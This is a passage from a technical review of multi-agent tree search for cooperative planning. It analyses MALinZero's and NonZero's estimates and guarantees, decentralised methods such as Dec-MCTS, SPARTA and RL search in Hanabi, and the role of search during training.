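c · P(s,a) · trace(V) · √( aᵀ V⁻¹ a )

where trace(V) is the sum of V's diagonal entries and grows in proportion to the number of visits. According to the paper, this rule reduces to MuZero's PUCT when there is only one agent, but the formulas differ. With one agent and w = 1, V is diagonal, and its entry for action a is λ + N(s,a). If N is the total number of visits, the two bonuses are

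MALinZero: c · P(s,a) · (λd + N) / √( λ + N(s,a) )

PUCT: c · P(s,a) · √N / ( 1 + N(s,a) )

If an action keeps a fixed share of the N visits, its PUCT bonus shrinks as 1/√N, while its MALinZero bonus grows as √N. Exploration in MALinZero therefore increasingly outweighs the value estimates as the search continues. The following table uses two actions with priors of 0.5, values of 0.6 and 0.5, and c = 1.25.

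| Visits to the node | Worse action's share under PUCT | Worse action's share under MALinZero's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 49.9% |

In the long run, each action's share of the visits becomes proportional to the square of its prior, regardless of its value. With priors of 0.9 and 0.1, the second action would get about 1% of the visits even if it were much better. A smaller c would delay this but not prevent it, and the paper does not give the c it uses.

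The paper's stated reason for using trace(V) without a square root is that the other factor already has one. Moving the square root to the trace, as √trace(V) · aᵀV⁻¹a, would give √(λd + N) / (λ + N(s,a)), which is almost exactly PUCT when λ is 1. The extra exploration from the paper's form may do little harm in searches with 50 or 100 simulations and at most seven children, but no experiment compares the two forms.

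### Fitting the climbing game

The table shows the climbing game's payoffs and their best fit by a sum of per-agent terms, found by ordinary least squares with all nine joint actions weighted equally.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 11, fitted −9.2 | −30, fitted −10.6 | 0, fitted 0.8 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −30, fitted −8.6 | 7, fitted −9.9 | 6, fitted 1.4 |
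| **Agent 1: C** | 0, fitted −1.2 | 0, fitted −2.6 | 5, fitted 8.8 |

The joint action with the highest fitted value is (C, C), which has a payoff of 5, while the best joint action ranks seventh of nine. Each fitted value is the row average plus the column average minus the overall average. Summing per-agent values therefore has the same weakness as rating each action by its average payoff, a problem that *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* calls a *shadowed equilibrium*.

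More simulations may not correct the choice. If the search then visits (C, C) almost every time, the fitted value for (C, C) falls to the true 5. The next-highest fitted value is about −0.1, for (B, C), whose true payoff is 6. Only the exploration bonus can move the search away from (C, C), even though one agent could improve the payoff by switching to B on its own.

The order of the fitted values depends on which joint actions the search has tried. If it has tried only (A, A), (B, B) and (C, C), the sum can match all three payoffs exactly, which ranks (A, A) first. The problem may therefore not appear when there are few children, provided they include the best joint action.

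*Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* found a similar failure with neural networks in a larger climbing game. Only the network that scored every pair of agents ranked the best joint action correctly. A network that scored larger groups gave that action a large negative value. This is probably because negative terms reduce the error on the many bad joint actions that contain the same individual actions, even though they make one estimate very wrong.

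### The asymmetric loss

MALinZero tries to reduce this problem by penalising underestimates more than overestimates. It gives a squared error a weight of 1 if the return was higher than the estimate and 0.75 if it was lower. The idea comes from Weighted QMIX, a version of QMIX that gives more weight to good joint actions.

In the climbing game, these weights barely change the result. Fitting all nine payoffs with them raises (A, A) from −9.2 to −6.7 and lowers (C, C) from 8.8 to 8.0, so (C, C) still ranks first by a wide margin. For (A, A) to rank first, the weight on overestimates would have to fall below about 0.11, so that an underestimate counted about nine times as much as an overestimate. With weights that uneven, the estimates would follow the luckiest returns when payoffs are noisy.

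*Weighted QMIX* itself does better in a similar game. *Heterogeneous Value Decomposition Policy Fusion for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2025) compares several methods on a payoff table with one risky best joint action and two safe alternatives. QMIX chose one of the safe ones. The table that Weighted QMIX learned gave 7.99 to the best joint action and about 3 to the safe ones, although the method can still choose wrongly, according to the paper. No sum of per-agent terms could produce that table, but Weighted QMIX also trains an unrestricted estimate of joint values, which can represent such a table. MALinZero keeps an ordinary average return for each child, but its selection rule uses the sum of per-agent terms instead.

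### The regret bound and its assumption

The main theoretical result in *MALinZero* is a bound on regret, the total loss from choosing worse joint actions. After T simulations, the regret of LinUCT is at most of order

n · d · √(μT) · ln T

where μ is the largest weight in the loss. The number of joint actions does not appear, so adding an agent raises the bound in proportion instead of multiplying it by d.

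The proof assumes that the expected return is exactly a sum of per-agent terms. Coordination traps cannot exist under this assumption, since each agent's best action is the same whatever the others do. The proof also requires the terms to stay fixed, but returns inside a search tree change. Finally, the proof covers the rule with β, but the search uses the other bonus.

The bound is also too loose to describe a short search. With eight agents, ten actions each, 100 simulations and all constants set to 1, the bound is about 3,700, but the search cannot lose more than 100 in total if each wrong choice loses at most 1. The bound falls below the number of simulations only after about 1.3 million simulations.

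### NonZero and the mixed difference

In NonZero, published in May 2026, Tang and colleagues replace the plain sum with a curved function and look explicitly for pairs of agents that should change together. Each node keeps a small set of candidate joint actions, again 3 in MatGame and 7 in StarCraft. The method estimates the value of a joint action as

η(a) = k · asinh( θ·φ(a) )

where φ(a) is a list of features that describes the joint action and k is a constant. The function asinh is nearly a straight line around 0 and flattens like a logarithm further out, so asinh(1) is 0.88 and asinh(100) is only 5.3. When the search adds a node, a *hypernetwork*, a network whose output is the parameters of another model, supplies the starting values of θ for it. The search then adjusts them. This addresses a weakness of MALinZero, because the first estimate at a node can draw on experience from earlier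 searches.

NonZero looks for improvements near the current candidates. It ranks changes by one agent by their predicted gain. For changes by two agents it uses the *mixed difference*:

D = r(both change) − r(only the first) − r(only the second) + r(neither)

D is 0 if the two agents' effects simply add up. From the trap at (B, B) in the climbing game, the two agents can change their actions together in four ways.

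| Change from (B, B) | New payoff | Gain | Mixed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both to A | 11 | +4 | 78 |
| Agent 1 to C, agent 2 to A | 0 | −7 | 37 |
| Agent 1 to A, agent 2 to C | 0 | −7 | 31 |
| Both to C | 5 | −2 | 6 |

Changing one agent from B to A at (B, B) loses 37 points, but the mixed difference correctly singles out changing both. The mixed difference measures how strongly the two changes interact, not whether they help. Going back from (A, A) to (B, B) has the same mixed difference, 78, but loses 4 points, so a search must also check the new payoff.

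The pseudocode doesn't make clear how these scores are used. For every sampled child, it picks one random change for each of two agents, then scores one change alone and both together. It ends without adding the changed joint actions to the candidate set, although the paper's text describes such proposals. At this step it scores a two-agent change by its total gain, and it computes the true mixed difference only later, when the search updates θ.

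Random picks also cover little of the space. With eight agents and ten actions each, the search checks three of the 2,268 two-agent changes possible from each child at a node with three children. Finding a particular two-agent change therefore depends on many visits or on what the network has already learned.

### What the estimate can represent

The appendix does not specify the features φ(a). If they are the same vectors of zeros and ones that MALinZero uses, θ·φ(a) is a sum of per-agent terms and asinh only stretches or compresses its scale, so the estimate cannot represent a coordination trap.

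Suppose the estimate rates (A, A) above (B, B). Because asinh is strictly increasing, the sum of the agents' terms must also be higher for (A, A), so at least one agent has a higher term for A than for B. According to the estimate, that agent could improve on (B, B) by switching to A while the other keeps B, but in a trap no agent can do so. The same argument works for any number of agents.

An estimate of this kind can still rank the best joint action highest. A plain sum fitted only to the four combinations of A and B gives −8.5 for (A, A), −10.5 for each mismatched pair and −12.5 for (B, B). It ranks the two matched pairs correctly, but wrongly suggests that one agent switching to A alone would improve on (B, B). When action C is added to the fit, the sum is highest at (C, C) instead of (A, A).

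Any help with traps would therefore have to come from the learned reward model. NonZero uses MAZero's reward network, which takes the whole joint action as input, so it can represent the climbing game. During backup, the search uses this network to predict the rewards with neither change, each change alone, and both changes, and it trains θ to match the differences. But θ cannot represent a trap if the features are vectors of zeros and ones, so the information would have to enter the search through the candidates. If φ(a) contained features for pairs of agents, the estimate could represent traps between two agents directly.

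The reward network predicts only the reward of the current step. If two robots must move together now to deliver a parcel three steps later, the immediate reward is 0 whether they coordinate or not, so the mixed difference of the rewards is also 0. The value network could predict the later benefit, but the pseudocode does not use that network to compute these differences.

### NonZero's guarantees

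Tang and colleagues prove a bound on *local regret*, which counts the rounds in which the current joint action is not yet close to a local optimum. The expected count after T rounds is at most

( 1 + C · √(4T · R) ) · K(ε)

where C is a constant and R measures how flexible the estimate is. R grows as √T, so the bound grows as T^(3/4), and the share of such rounds falls as T^(−1/4). The last factor, K(ε), is at least 4ζ/ε², where ε is the required precision and ζ limits how sharply the payoffs curve.

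At ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.5, K(ε) is already 200, so the bound exceeds the total number of rounds in a search with 100 simulations. Each step in the proof also moves through a continuous feature space, and the next point may not correspond to any joint action.

A local optimum can also be a poor result. For example, if the three robots that must lift a crate together are all waiting, changing the actions of only one or two of them gains nothing. Waiting is then a local optimum, and the search can stay there without violating the guarantee.

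NonZero's other theorem concerns speed. It states that ordinary bandit search needs at least

exp( c · n · d ) / poly( n·d, 1/ε )

times as many rounds as NonZero, where c is a fixed constant and poly is some polynomial. This cannot be right in general, because plain enumeration needs only dⁿ trials, or about dⁿ/ε² with noisy payoffs. A method cannot save more trials than the slower method uses.

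The error is in the last step of the proof, which rewrites dⁿ as exp(c·n·d) with c = ln d / d and wrongly assumes that c is at least (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35, for every d ≥ 2. In fact, ln d / d shrinks toward 0 as d grows, and with ten actions per agent it is already 0.23. For two agents with 100 actions each, exp(0.35·n·d) is about 10³⁰, but there are only 10,000 joint actions.

With the correct expression, NonZero's advantage over enumeration is dⁿ/(n·d) times a factor that depends on the precision. The advantage is still exponential in the number of agents, but the precision factor can outweigh this. NonZero's bound on the number of rounds it needs is of order (K(ε)/ε)⁴ · n·d. For eight agents with ten actions each, with K(ε) = 200, ε = 0.1 and the unspecified constants set to 1, the bound is about 10¹⁵ rounds, compared with 10¹⁰ for enumeration.

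The comparison also favours NonZero because its task is easier. NonZero needs to find only a local optimum in tables that fit its model, whereas the ordinary search must find the best joint action in a table without any structure.

### Results on MatGame

MatGame should be the most direct test of these estimates, since the team's joint action determines the reward immediately, but its settings make the test easy. In the linear version, the reward is the sum of the agents' action numbers, so every agent should choose its highest-numbered action whatever the others do. This is exactly the structure MALinZero assumes. The "non-linear" version adds random noise to the sum, with a standard deviation of about 2.6.

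If the noise is fixed for each joint action, the additive part still accounts for 90% of the payoff variance in the largest game. If the noise is redrawn at each step, the expected payoffs are exactly additive. Neither version of the game is designed to include a coordination trap.

The *MALinZero* and *NonZero* papers report identical scores for the older methods, so their results fit in one table. Scores are averages over three random seeds.

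| Agents × actions | Version | Steps | QMIX | MAPPO | MAZero | MALinZero | NonZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 3 | non-linear | 1,000 | 49.1 | 49.5 | 47.6 | 49.6 | 49.9 |
| 4 × 5 | linear | 2,000 | 190.2 | 189.8 | 191.7 | 197.4 | 198.9 |
| 6 × 8 | non-linear | 2,000 | 431.7 | 430.1 | 443.9 | 451.1 | 457.2 |
| 8 × 10 | linear | 2,000 | 679.4 | 681.8 | 692.7 | 705.2 | 712.4 |
| 8 × 10 | non-linear | 1,000 | 558.7 | 561.4 | 615.2 | 630.1 | 637.2 |
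| 8 × 10 | non-linear | 2,000 | 648.2 | 657.1 | 672.3 | 693.4 | 697.1 |

The scores look like totals over ten rounds, since the best score in the linear game with two agents and three actions is 59.9, and ten rounds at the maximum of 6 points would give 60. If so, the maximum in the largest linear game is 800, random play earns about 440, and all the methods in the table reach 85% to 89% of the maximum after 2,000 steps.

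Tang and colleagues report an improvement of up to 14% for NonZero, which is its lead over QMIX on the largest non-linear game after 1,000 steps. Its lead over MAZero, the strongest older method on that game, is 3.6%, or 22 points. The scores of NonZero and MAZero have standard deviations of 17 to 19 points across runs, so with three seeds the standard error of the difference is about 15 points. The evidence that NonZero outperforms MAZero on that game is therefore weak.

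NonZero cites MALinZero but omits it from its table. Their scores in the same game differ by 7 points, or 1.1%, which is well within the noise. NonZero scored higher in 15 of the 16 combinations of game and training length, usually by about 1%. This suggests a small real advantage, but the 16 results are not independent, because each game appears twice at different points in training.

The policy prior matters more in these tests than either new search rule. Removing the prior from MAZero's search lowers its score on the largest non-linear game from 615 to 537 after 1,000 steps. Replacing MAZero's search with MALinZero's adds 15 points, and NonZero's adds 22.

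Both papers also report ablations in two MatGame settings. MALinZero did worse without the new children, the asymmetric loss, or both. Removing the second-order differences hurt NonZero more than removing the hypernetwork. In a purely additive game, however, every true mixed difference is 0, so the benefit there cannot come from finding pairs that must change together. The extra reward predictions may instead help by giving θ more training data.

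### Results on the StarCraft maps

On SMAC, both methods won more than 95% of games on all three maps tested, with three seeds per method. A symposium paper by Tang and colleagues, which presents MALinZero's method again with the same MatGame scores, lists the maps as 2m_vs_1z, 3m and so_many_baneling. MAZero had won 96% to 100% of games on these maps in its own tests, so there was little room for a higher final win rate.

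MALinZero needed 50% to 70% fewer steps than MAZero to reach the same win rate, and on 3m it passed 90% after about 10,000 steps. Tang and colleagues report the same reduction for NonZero. In both comparisons, MAZero sampled 7 joint actions per node, although its developers had used 10, and the budget was kept at 100 simulations. Since MALinZero and MAZero use the same networks, policy loss and simulation budget, the change in search is the most likely cause of the faster learning.

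The gains were larger on SMACv2, where start positions and unit types change from game to game. The tests used three five-against-five maps, one for each StarCraft faction. MALinZero won about twice as many games as the older methods on the Protoss and Zerg maps and nearly twice as many on the Terran map. NonZero's win rate on the Protoss and Zerg maps was nearly twice that of the best older method.

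These results are the best evidence that per-agent estimates help, because StarCraft payoffs are not designed to be sums of per-agent parts. Some kills, for example, need two marines to fire together. But much of an agent's contribution, such as staying alive or hitting any enemy at all, may add up well enough for a sum to guide the search. The experiments do not measure how additive the payoffs are, and neither paper tests its method on the climbing game or any other task with a known trap.

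## Separate search trees for each agent

The searches described so far mostly use one planner to choose actions for the whole team. Each agent can instead grow its own tree, which branches only on that agent's actions. With eight agents and ten actions each, a node has 10 branches instead of 10⁸. The simulator still needs an action for every agent, so a model of the teammates supplies their actions at each simulated step.

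If the teammates' policies are fixed, each agent's planning problem is an ordinary single-agent MDP. Suppose robot 2 drives north from a certain cell nine times in ten. Robot 1's search treats robot 2's movements as part of the environment's randomness, like wheels that sometimes slip. Standard tree search works unchanged and, given enough simulations, finds the best reply to the modeled teammates. If the real teammates act differently, that reply can be bad.

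### Good plans against outdated models

Two robots meet at an aisle that is wide enough for only one. The team earns 1 if exactly one robot goes, 0 if both wait and −5 if both go and collide. After every round, each robot updates its model to predict that the other will repeat its last action. Both robots waited last time, so each now predicts that the other will wait.

| Round | Each robot's prediction for the other | Best reply | Predicted payoff | Actual payoff |
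|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | waits | go | 1 | −5 |
| 2 | goes | wait | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | waits | go | 1 | −5 |

More simulations would not help, because each search already finds the correct action given its prediction of the other robot. The predictions are wrong because both robots change their behaviour at the same time. If only robot 2 updates after the first collision, it predicts that robot 1 will go, so it waits. The team earns 1, and robot 1's old prediction that robot 2 would wait is now correct.

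### Exchanging plans during the search

Robots that can communicate can send each other their plans while they are still searching. In *Dec-MCTS*, Best, Cliff and colleagues (2019) developed a decentralised tree search that works this way. Each robot repeats a three-step cycle until its computing time runs out.

1. **Search.** Grow the robot's own tree. In each simulation, draw a sequence of actions for every teammate from the latest plans received, and score the combined result.
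2. **Summarise.** Pick the most promising action sequences in the tree, and adjust the probability that the robot will follow each one.
3. **Communicate.** Broadcast these sequences with their probabilities. If a teammate's message does not arrive, keep using its last one.

The robot then executes the first action of its most probable sequence and plans again. With the teammates' plans fixed, the update in step 2 settles at probabilities

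q(x) ∝ exp( E[f | x] / β )

where E[f | x] is the expected score of sequence x. If two sequences are worth 8 and 6, the better one gets 88% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.5. Best and colleagues lower β gradually, so the robots commit to their plans step by step.

Gradual commitment can prevent the repeated collisions in the aisle. If each robot goes with probability 1/7, going and waiting are equally good for the other. If robot 1 becomes slightly more likely to go, waiting becomes better for robot 2, and as robot 2 becomes more likely to wait, going becomes better for robot 1. Once β is low enough, a small random difference leads one robot to go and the other to wait.

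A teammate's new plan also makes old simulation results misleading. Best and colleagues therefore replace the plain average in UCT with a discounted one:

Q(a) = Σ γ^(t−u) · F_u / Σ γ^(t−u)

Both sums run over the earlier simulations u that chose action a. F_u is the score of simulation u, and t is the current simulation. The exploration bonus uses visit counts discounted in the same way. Suppose an action returned 1 in ten simulations, and then a teammate changed its plan and the action returned 0 in the next ten. The plain average is 0.5, but with γ = 0.9 the discounted average is 0.26.

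Best and colleagues prove that the search at the root still converges if the number of such changes stays bounded. They give no guarantee for the complete algorithm, because each robot's search changes the plans the other robots are searching against.

In their main test, Best and colleagues gave eight simulated robots a limited travel distance in which to visit target areas worth 1 to 10 points each. They compared separate trees with a single central tree that had one robot's choice per level. After two minutes of planning, the separate trees collected a median of 7% more reward and did better on 91 of 100 random maps. The separate trees had more computing power, because they ran in parallel while the central search was mostly sequential. Best and colleagues expect the advantage would remain after correcting for this, but did not measure it.

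In this task, the separate trees did 31% worse than the central search when the robots exchanged no messages. Losing half of the messages made no significant difference, and even with 97% lost, the robots did significantly better than without communication.

In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Exploration with Probabilistic Peer Intent and Multi-hop Plan Propagation*, Jamwal, Chebrolu and Kalyanakrishnan (2026) turn the planned paths that teammates share into a continuous map of where they will probably go. Each robot uses this map to score actions in its own search. Robots can also relay plans beyond direct radio range. Both changes can improve exploration, and which one helps more depends on the environment and team size.

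### Learned models of teammates

Robots that cannot exchange messages can learn to predict each other from earlier episodes. *Decentralized MCTS via Learned Teammate Models* (Czechowski and Oliehoek, 2020) does this with a method called ABC, for "alternate maximization with behavioural cloning". ABC starts by modelling every teammate with a hand-written rule, then repeats four steps.

1. All agents play simulated episodes, each with its own tree search and its own models of the others.
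2. For each agent, a neural network learns to predict that agent's action from the state.
3. One agent replaces its models of its teammates with these networks.
4. The other agents keep their old models and continue to behave as before. In the next round, a different agent updates.

Updating one agent at a time ensures that the team does not get worse. The updating agent finds the best reply to what its teammates really do. Since it could have kept its old policy, the best reply is at least as good for the shared reward:

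V(BRᵢ(π)) ≥ V(π)

Here π is the team's joint policy, and BRᵢ(π) is the same policy with agent i switched to its best reply. There are finitely many policies, so the value must eventually stop rising. No agent can then improve by changing alone, so the result is a Nash equilibrium. If two agents update at once, each replies to a policy the other is abandoning, as in the aisle, and they may repeat this forever.

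After one agent updates, the other agents' models of it are outdated. The argument still holds because it depends only on how the other agents act. They still use their old models, so they act as before, and the updating agent's predictions of their behaviour remain correct.

The guarantee requires every search to run enough simulations to find the exact best reply, and the networks to reproduce the teammates' policies perfectly. It also assumes that every agent sees the full state. In the experiments, each agent ran 20,000 simulations per decision, but the networks were imperfect. When new tasks appeared at random, performance sometimes fell after more than three rounds, which Czechowski and Oliehoek attribute to imperfect learning. The searches also gave each robot a bonus of 0.7 for every task it completed itself, so they did not maximise exactly the shared reward in the proof.

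Every coordination trap is a Nash equilibrium, so an equilibrium can still be a poor plan. In the climbing game, suppose agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays C, for a payoff of 0. If agent 2 updates first, it switches to A and the team gets 11, the best possible payoff. If agent 1 updates first, it switches to B, agent 2 then switches to B too, and the team stays at 7. Czechowski and Oliehoek suggest randomising the order of updates, collecting several equilibria and keeping the best. From (C, C), however, either order ends at 7, so the starting policies matter too.

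ABC was tested on a grid where robots have ten steps to clean up litter. On a small map with two robots and eight pieces of litter, the robots collected about 5.5 pieces on average with the hand-written models. Each robot assumed that the other would take the piles of two, so both went for the single pieces. After one update, they collected about 7.9 pieces on average.

With four robots and 22 pieces, all the robots started in the middle and first headed for the largest piles. After learning each other's directions, they spread out and came close to the best possible result. Czechowski and Oliehoek chose these maps because they expected the hand-written models to fail there. They think those models are already close to optimal on more typical maps, so the gains there would be small.

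### Crediting each agent with its marginal effect

Even with good predictions, the team's total reward is a noisy guide to one agent's actions. *Difference evaluations* credit each agent with the amount by which its presence changes the result:

Dᵢ = G(whole team) − G(team without agent i)

where G is the team's reward. Dec-MCTS scores its simulations in this way, too. Suppose that robots 1 and 2 both drive to goal A, robot 3 drives to goal B, and each goal pays 100 points once. The team earns 200. Without robot 1, robot 2 would still reach A, so robot 1's credit is 0, and the same is true of robot 2. Robot 3's credit is 100. If all three searches used the team's reward, each would record 200, and robots 1 and 2 would not learn that one of them was redundant.

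The credits from difference evaluations don't have to add up to the team's reward. Here robots 1 and 2 each get zero, whereas Shapley values would give them 50 each. If both robots respond by leaving for other goals, nobody reaches A, so simultaneous updates are still a problem.

Zerbel and Yliniemi (2019), in *Multiagent Monte Carlo Tree Search*, tested the method with 200 to 1,000 agents and an equal number of goals on a 100×100 grid. In each episode, every agent searched its own tree, all agents carried out their best plans, and each agent then updated its tree with the credit it had earned. After 500 episodes, agents that used difference evaluations captured an average of 79.2% of the goals, compared with 61.7% for agents that used only their own rewards and 38.6% for agents that used the team's reward. With 1,000 agents, difference evaluations led to a total score 31.4% higher than individual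 rewards did and 88.9% higher than the team's reward did.

The agents in this test interact mainly by going to the same goal, which is the kind of waste that difference evaluations detect best. Difference evaluations cannot remove a coordination trap, because the subtracted term, G without agent i, does not depend on agent i's action. Subtracting it leaves the ranking of that agent's actions against fixed teammates unchanged.

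### When agents see different things

In a Dec-POMDP, each agent chooses actions based on its own observations, so the agents' trees start from different *beliefs*, which are probabilities for the parts of the state an agent cannot see. An agent updates its beliefs partly from its teammates' actions, which requires knowing how they choose those actions. If a teammate's search picks an unexpected action, the others may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

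The card game Hanabi is a common test of this problem. Players try to play cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They see their partners' cards but not their own, and they can give only a limited number of hints. Players also reveal information with every action, because their partners can infer why they chose it.

Suppose player 1 is equally likely to hold any of three hands. Player 2 sees the hand, and both players have agreed on a policy, called the *blueprint*. Under the blueprint, player 2 takes action X if player 1 holds hand 1 or hand 3, and action Y if player 1 holds hand 2. When player 2 takes X, player 1 concludes that hands 1 and 3 each have probability ½ and that hand 2 is impossible.

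Now suppose the hand is hand 2, but player 2 searches and finds that X is slightly better than Y. Player 1 then rules out the true hand. If player 1 also searches, all its simulations start from hands it does not hold.

Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2019) avoid this in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* by letting only one player search. Their method, SPARTA, looks one move ahead instead of building a deep tree. For each possible action, the searching player simulates many complete games in which everyone follows the blueprint from then on. It leaves the blueprint only if the estimated gain is more than 0.05 points. The partner may still misread the unexpected action, but the estimate accounts for any harm because the simulations include the partner's reaction.

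Lerer and colleagues also tested what happens when both players search and each wrongly assumes that the other follows the blueprint. With the hand-written SmartBot blueprint, the average score was 22.99 without search and 24.21 with one searcher. When both searched and deviated from the blueprint for any estimated gain, the average fell to about 14. Requiring a gain of at least 0.2 points raised it to as much as 24.18, still no better than one searcher. In some games, the players' beliefs would have ruled out every possible hand, so the researchers had to add some uncertainty about the partner's policy.

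Both players can search safely if each can reconstruct the other's search. When player 2 searches, player 1 repeats the search for every hand that player 1 might hold, using the same random numbers, and keeps only the hands for which the search chooses the action player 2 took. At the start of a two-player game, there can be nearly 10 million possible hands, so SPARTA postpones the reconstruction until later hints have ruled out enough of them. Until then, players who lack reliable beliefs follow the blueprint.

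The strongest blueprint, a learned policy, scored 24.08 on its own, 24.53 with one searcher and 24.61 with this joint procedure. The share of perfect games rose from 56.1% to 71.1% and then 75.5%. With SmartBot, the most thorough version of the joint procedure raised the score from 24.21 to 24.48 but used about 1,000 times as many simulated games as one searcher.

Lerer and colleagues prove that search cannot lower the expected score by more than

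2 · T · Δ · |A| / √N

where T is the length of the game, Δ the range of possible rewards, |A| the number of actions and N the number of simulated games per move. The bound is very loose. For 40 turns, 20 actions and a range of 25 points, it takes 1.6 billion simulated games per move to bring it down to 1 point. The measured scores are much stronger evidence that the method is safe.

Storing every possible hand becomes impractical in larger games. *Learned Belief Search* (2021) uses a learned estimate of the beliefs instead. In Hanabi, it kept much of the benefit of exact search with much less computation.

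Agents with different beliefs can still cooperate if those beliefs lead to the same choice. If robot 1 values two joint actions at 5.0 and 3.0 and robot 2 values them at 4.6 and 3.4, both pick the first. *Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing* (2024) builds on this idea. In its experiments, two robots with different camera data check whether their chosen actions agree and can share more data before they move.

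### Changing two players' behaviour together

SPARTA also has trouble with coordination traps. Suppose an unusual hint would help the team only if the partner then played a card that the blueprint would discard. In the simulations, the partner follows the blueprint, so the hint looks bad and the searching player never gives it.

Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, estimate that searching all two-move joint policies in Hanabi would require comparing about 20²⁰ of them. Before a move, their method, RL search, further trains the blueprint's neural network for a few thousand steps on games simulated from the current situation, instead of listing every policy. In the joint version, these games start from what all players know in common, and the training changes both players' policies together. The players adopt the new policy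 only if it beats the blueprint by a set margin in a test.

The table gives the average score and the share of perfect games over 2,000 games per entry. In the harder version, players have two hint tokens instead of eight.

| Method | Standard score | Standard perfect games | Two-hint score | Two-hint perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 24.23 | 63.2% | 22.99 | 17.5% |
| SPARTA, one searcher | 24.57 | 73.9% | 23.60 | 25.9% |
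| SPARTA, both players | 24.61 | 75.5% | 23.67 | 26.9% |
| RL search, one searcher | 24.59 | 75.1% | 23.61 | 27.9% |
| RL search, joint | 24.62 | 75.9% | 23.76 | 31.0% |

In the standard game, the four search methods are too close to rank. With two hints, the joint search leads SPARTA by less than two standard errors in average score, but by nearly three standard errors in perfect games. This suggests that changing both players' behaviour together helps when hints are scarce. The joint search took 180 seconds per move, compared with 4 seconds for SPARTA with one searcher. To simplify the engineering, Fickinger and colleagues ran the joint search once and gave the result to both players. Separate players would each have to reproduce it exactly.

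*Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information* (2020) also changes several players' policies at once. It computes every state's value under the current policy only once, then for each proposed change recalculates only how likely the players are to reach the affected states. With a million states and 1,000 proposed changes, this takes on the order of a million steps instead of a billion.

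### AlphaZero-style search from local views

Two projects combine separate searches with AlphaZero's neural guidance. In *Decentralized Monte Carlo Tree Search for Partially Observable Multi-agent Pathfinding*, Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues (2023) study agents that must reach their goals without colliding and receive a new goal whenever they reach one. Pitanov and colleagues planned routes centrally, but in this study each agent sees only its surroundings and can communicate little. Each agent builds a small MDP from its observations and searches it with a version of AlphaZero's method adapted to several agents. This MDP leaves out anything outside the agent's view, so the search cannot account for congestion further away.

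*Neural Tree Expansion for Multi-Robot Planning in Non-Cooperative Environments* (Rivière, Hönig and colleagues, 2021) uses two searches to train robots. The *expert* sees the whole state, plans for all the robots together and builds trees of 10,000 nodes. The *learner* runs on each robot, sees only the robots nearby and builds trees of 500 nodes. The learners play games against each other, the expert searches the positions that come up, and the policy network learns to predict each robot's part of the expert's action from that robot's local view. Both searches then use the improved network. Training became unstable when the expert built smaller trees.

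Each learner plans for all the robots it can see, on both teams, but carries out only its own part of the plan. Its teammates do the same from their own views, so cooperation depends on their plans being compatible.

The robots choose accelerations from a continuous range, so the search cannot list every action. With ten robots, the probability that a random joint action steers each one within a 90-degree range centered on the right direction is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. A learner's node has about five children, so random sampling would almost never include such an action. Rivière and colleagues therefore use the policy network to generate half of the new children and choose the rest at random to preserve some exploration.

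The method was tested on a game in which attackers try to reach a goal before defenders tag them. Three attackers played two defenders from 100 starting positions for every pairing of methods. The trained learner beat an untrained expert that used 20 times as many nodes, and came close to the trained expert. It clearly outperformed the best existing method from control theory in both attack and defence. In some games, one defender hurried to the goal while the other approached slowly so that it could still change direction.

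The learner averaged 11 milliseconds per decision, fast enough to fly small drones in real time, while the untrained expert averaged 277. During the flights, a central computer tracked all the drones and calculated what each one would have seen, so the flights tested planning from local views but not the drones' ability to sense each other.

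## Costs, tests and failures in practice

Rivière's drones ran a search for every decision, both in training and in flight. A team can also use search only during training, to choose the moves that generate the data and to produce the targets the network learns from. If most of the benefit of search comes from this use, the team can plan centrally during training and then act without a planner.

### Search in training and search at play time

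Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these uses in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* by training five versions of MuZero on two Atari games, a simplified Pacman, three simulated-body control tasks, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 9×9 Go. Versions that did not search to choose moves sampled them from the policy network, and versions without full search targets looked only one step ahead. The table gives median scores on a scale where 0% is an untrained network and 100% is full MuZero.

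| Training targets | Moves in training | Moves at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| one step ahead | policy network | policy network | 46.7% |
| full search | policy network | policy network | 68.5% |
| one step ahead | search | policy network | 66.7% |
| full search | search | policy network | 90.3% |
| full search | search | search | 100% |

Most tasks lost little when the search stopped after training. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging a two-jointed arm upright.

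The searches that helped in training could also be simple. Trees only two moves deep gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Replacing PUCT below the root with random draws from the policy network made no measurable difference except in Go. If that carries over to teams, the choice among joint actions matters less at deep nodes, where most of the methods in this report apply, than at the root. Hamrick and colleagues did not test any tasks with joint actions.

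Adding simulations at test time did not reliably help either. With 625 simulations per move, the trained programs scored a median of 4.7 points below their normal level. Giving the search a perfect simulator raised the median by only about 2 points, so errors in the learned model explain only part of the drop.

Without search, MAZero's agents kept about 90% of their win rate. The size of the drop is uncertain because results without search varied between training runs, with standard deviations of up to 19 points. If each figure averages three runs, as in the paper's main ablations, only the drop on 2s_vs_1sc exceeds two standard errors.

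Liu and colleagues present play without search as an ablation, which implies that MAZero used search at play time when they compared its win rates with those of other methods. That search needs a central planner because it reads every agent's hidden state, whereas agents trained with QMIX or MAPPO each act on their own observations. MAZero therefore had more information and more computation at test time. A like-for-like comparison would use its results without search, which Liu and colleagues give only for the end of training.

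Neither *MALinZero* nor *NonZero* states whether its agents search at test time, but they probably do, because both methods build on MAZero's networks and training losses. Neither paper reports a test without search, so it is unknown how much of the methods' advantage would remain under decentralised execution.

### What a search costs

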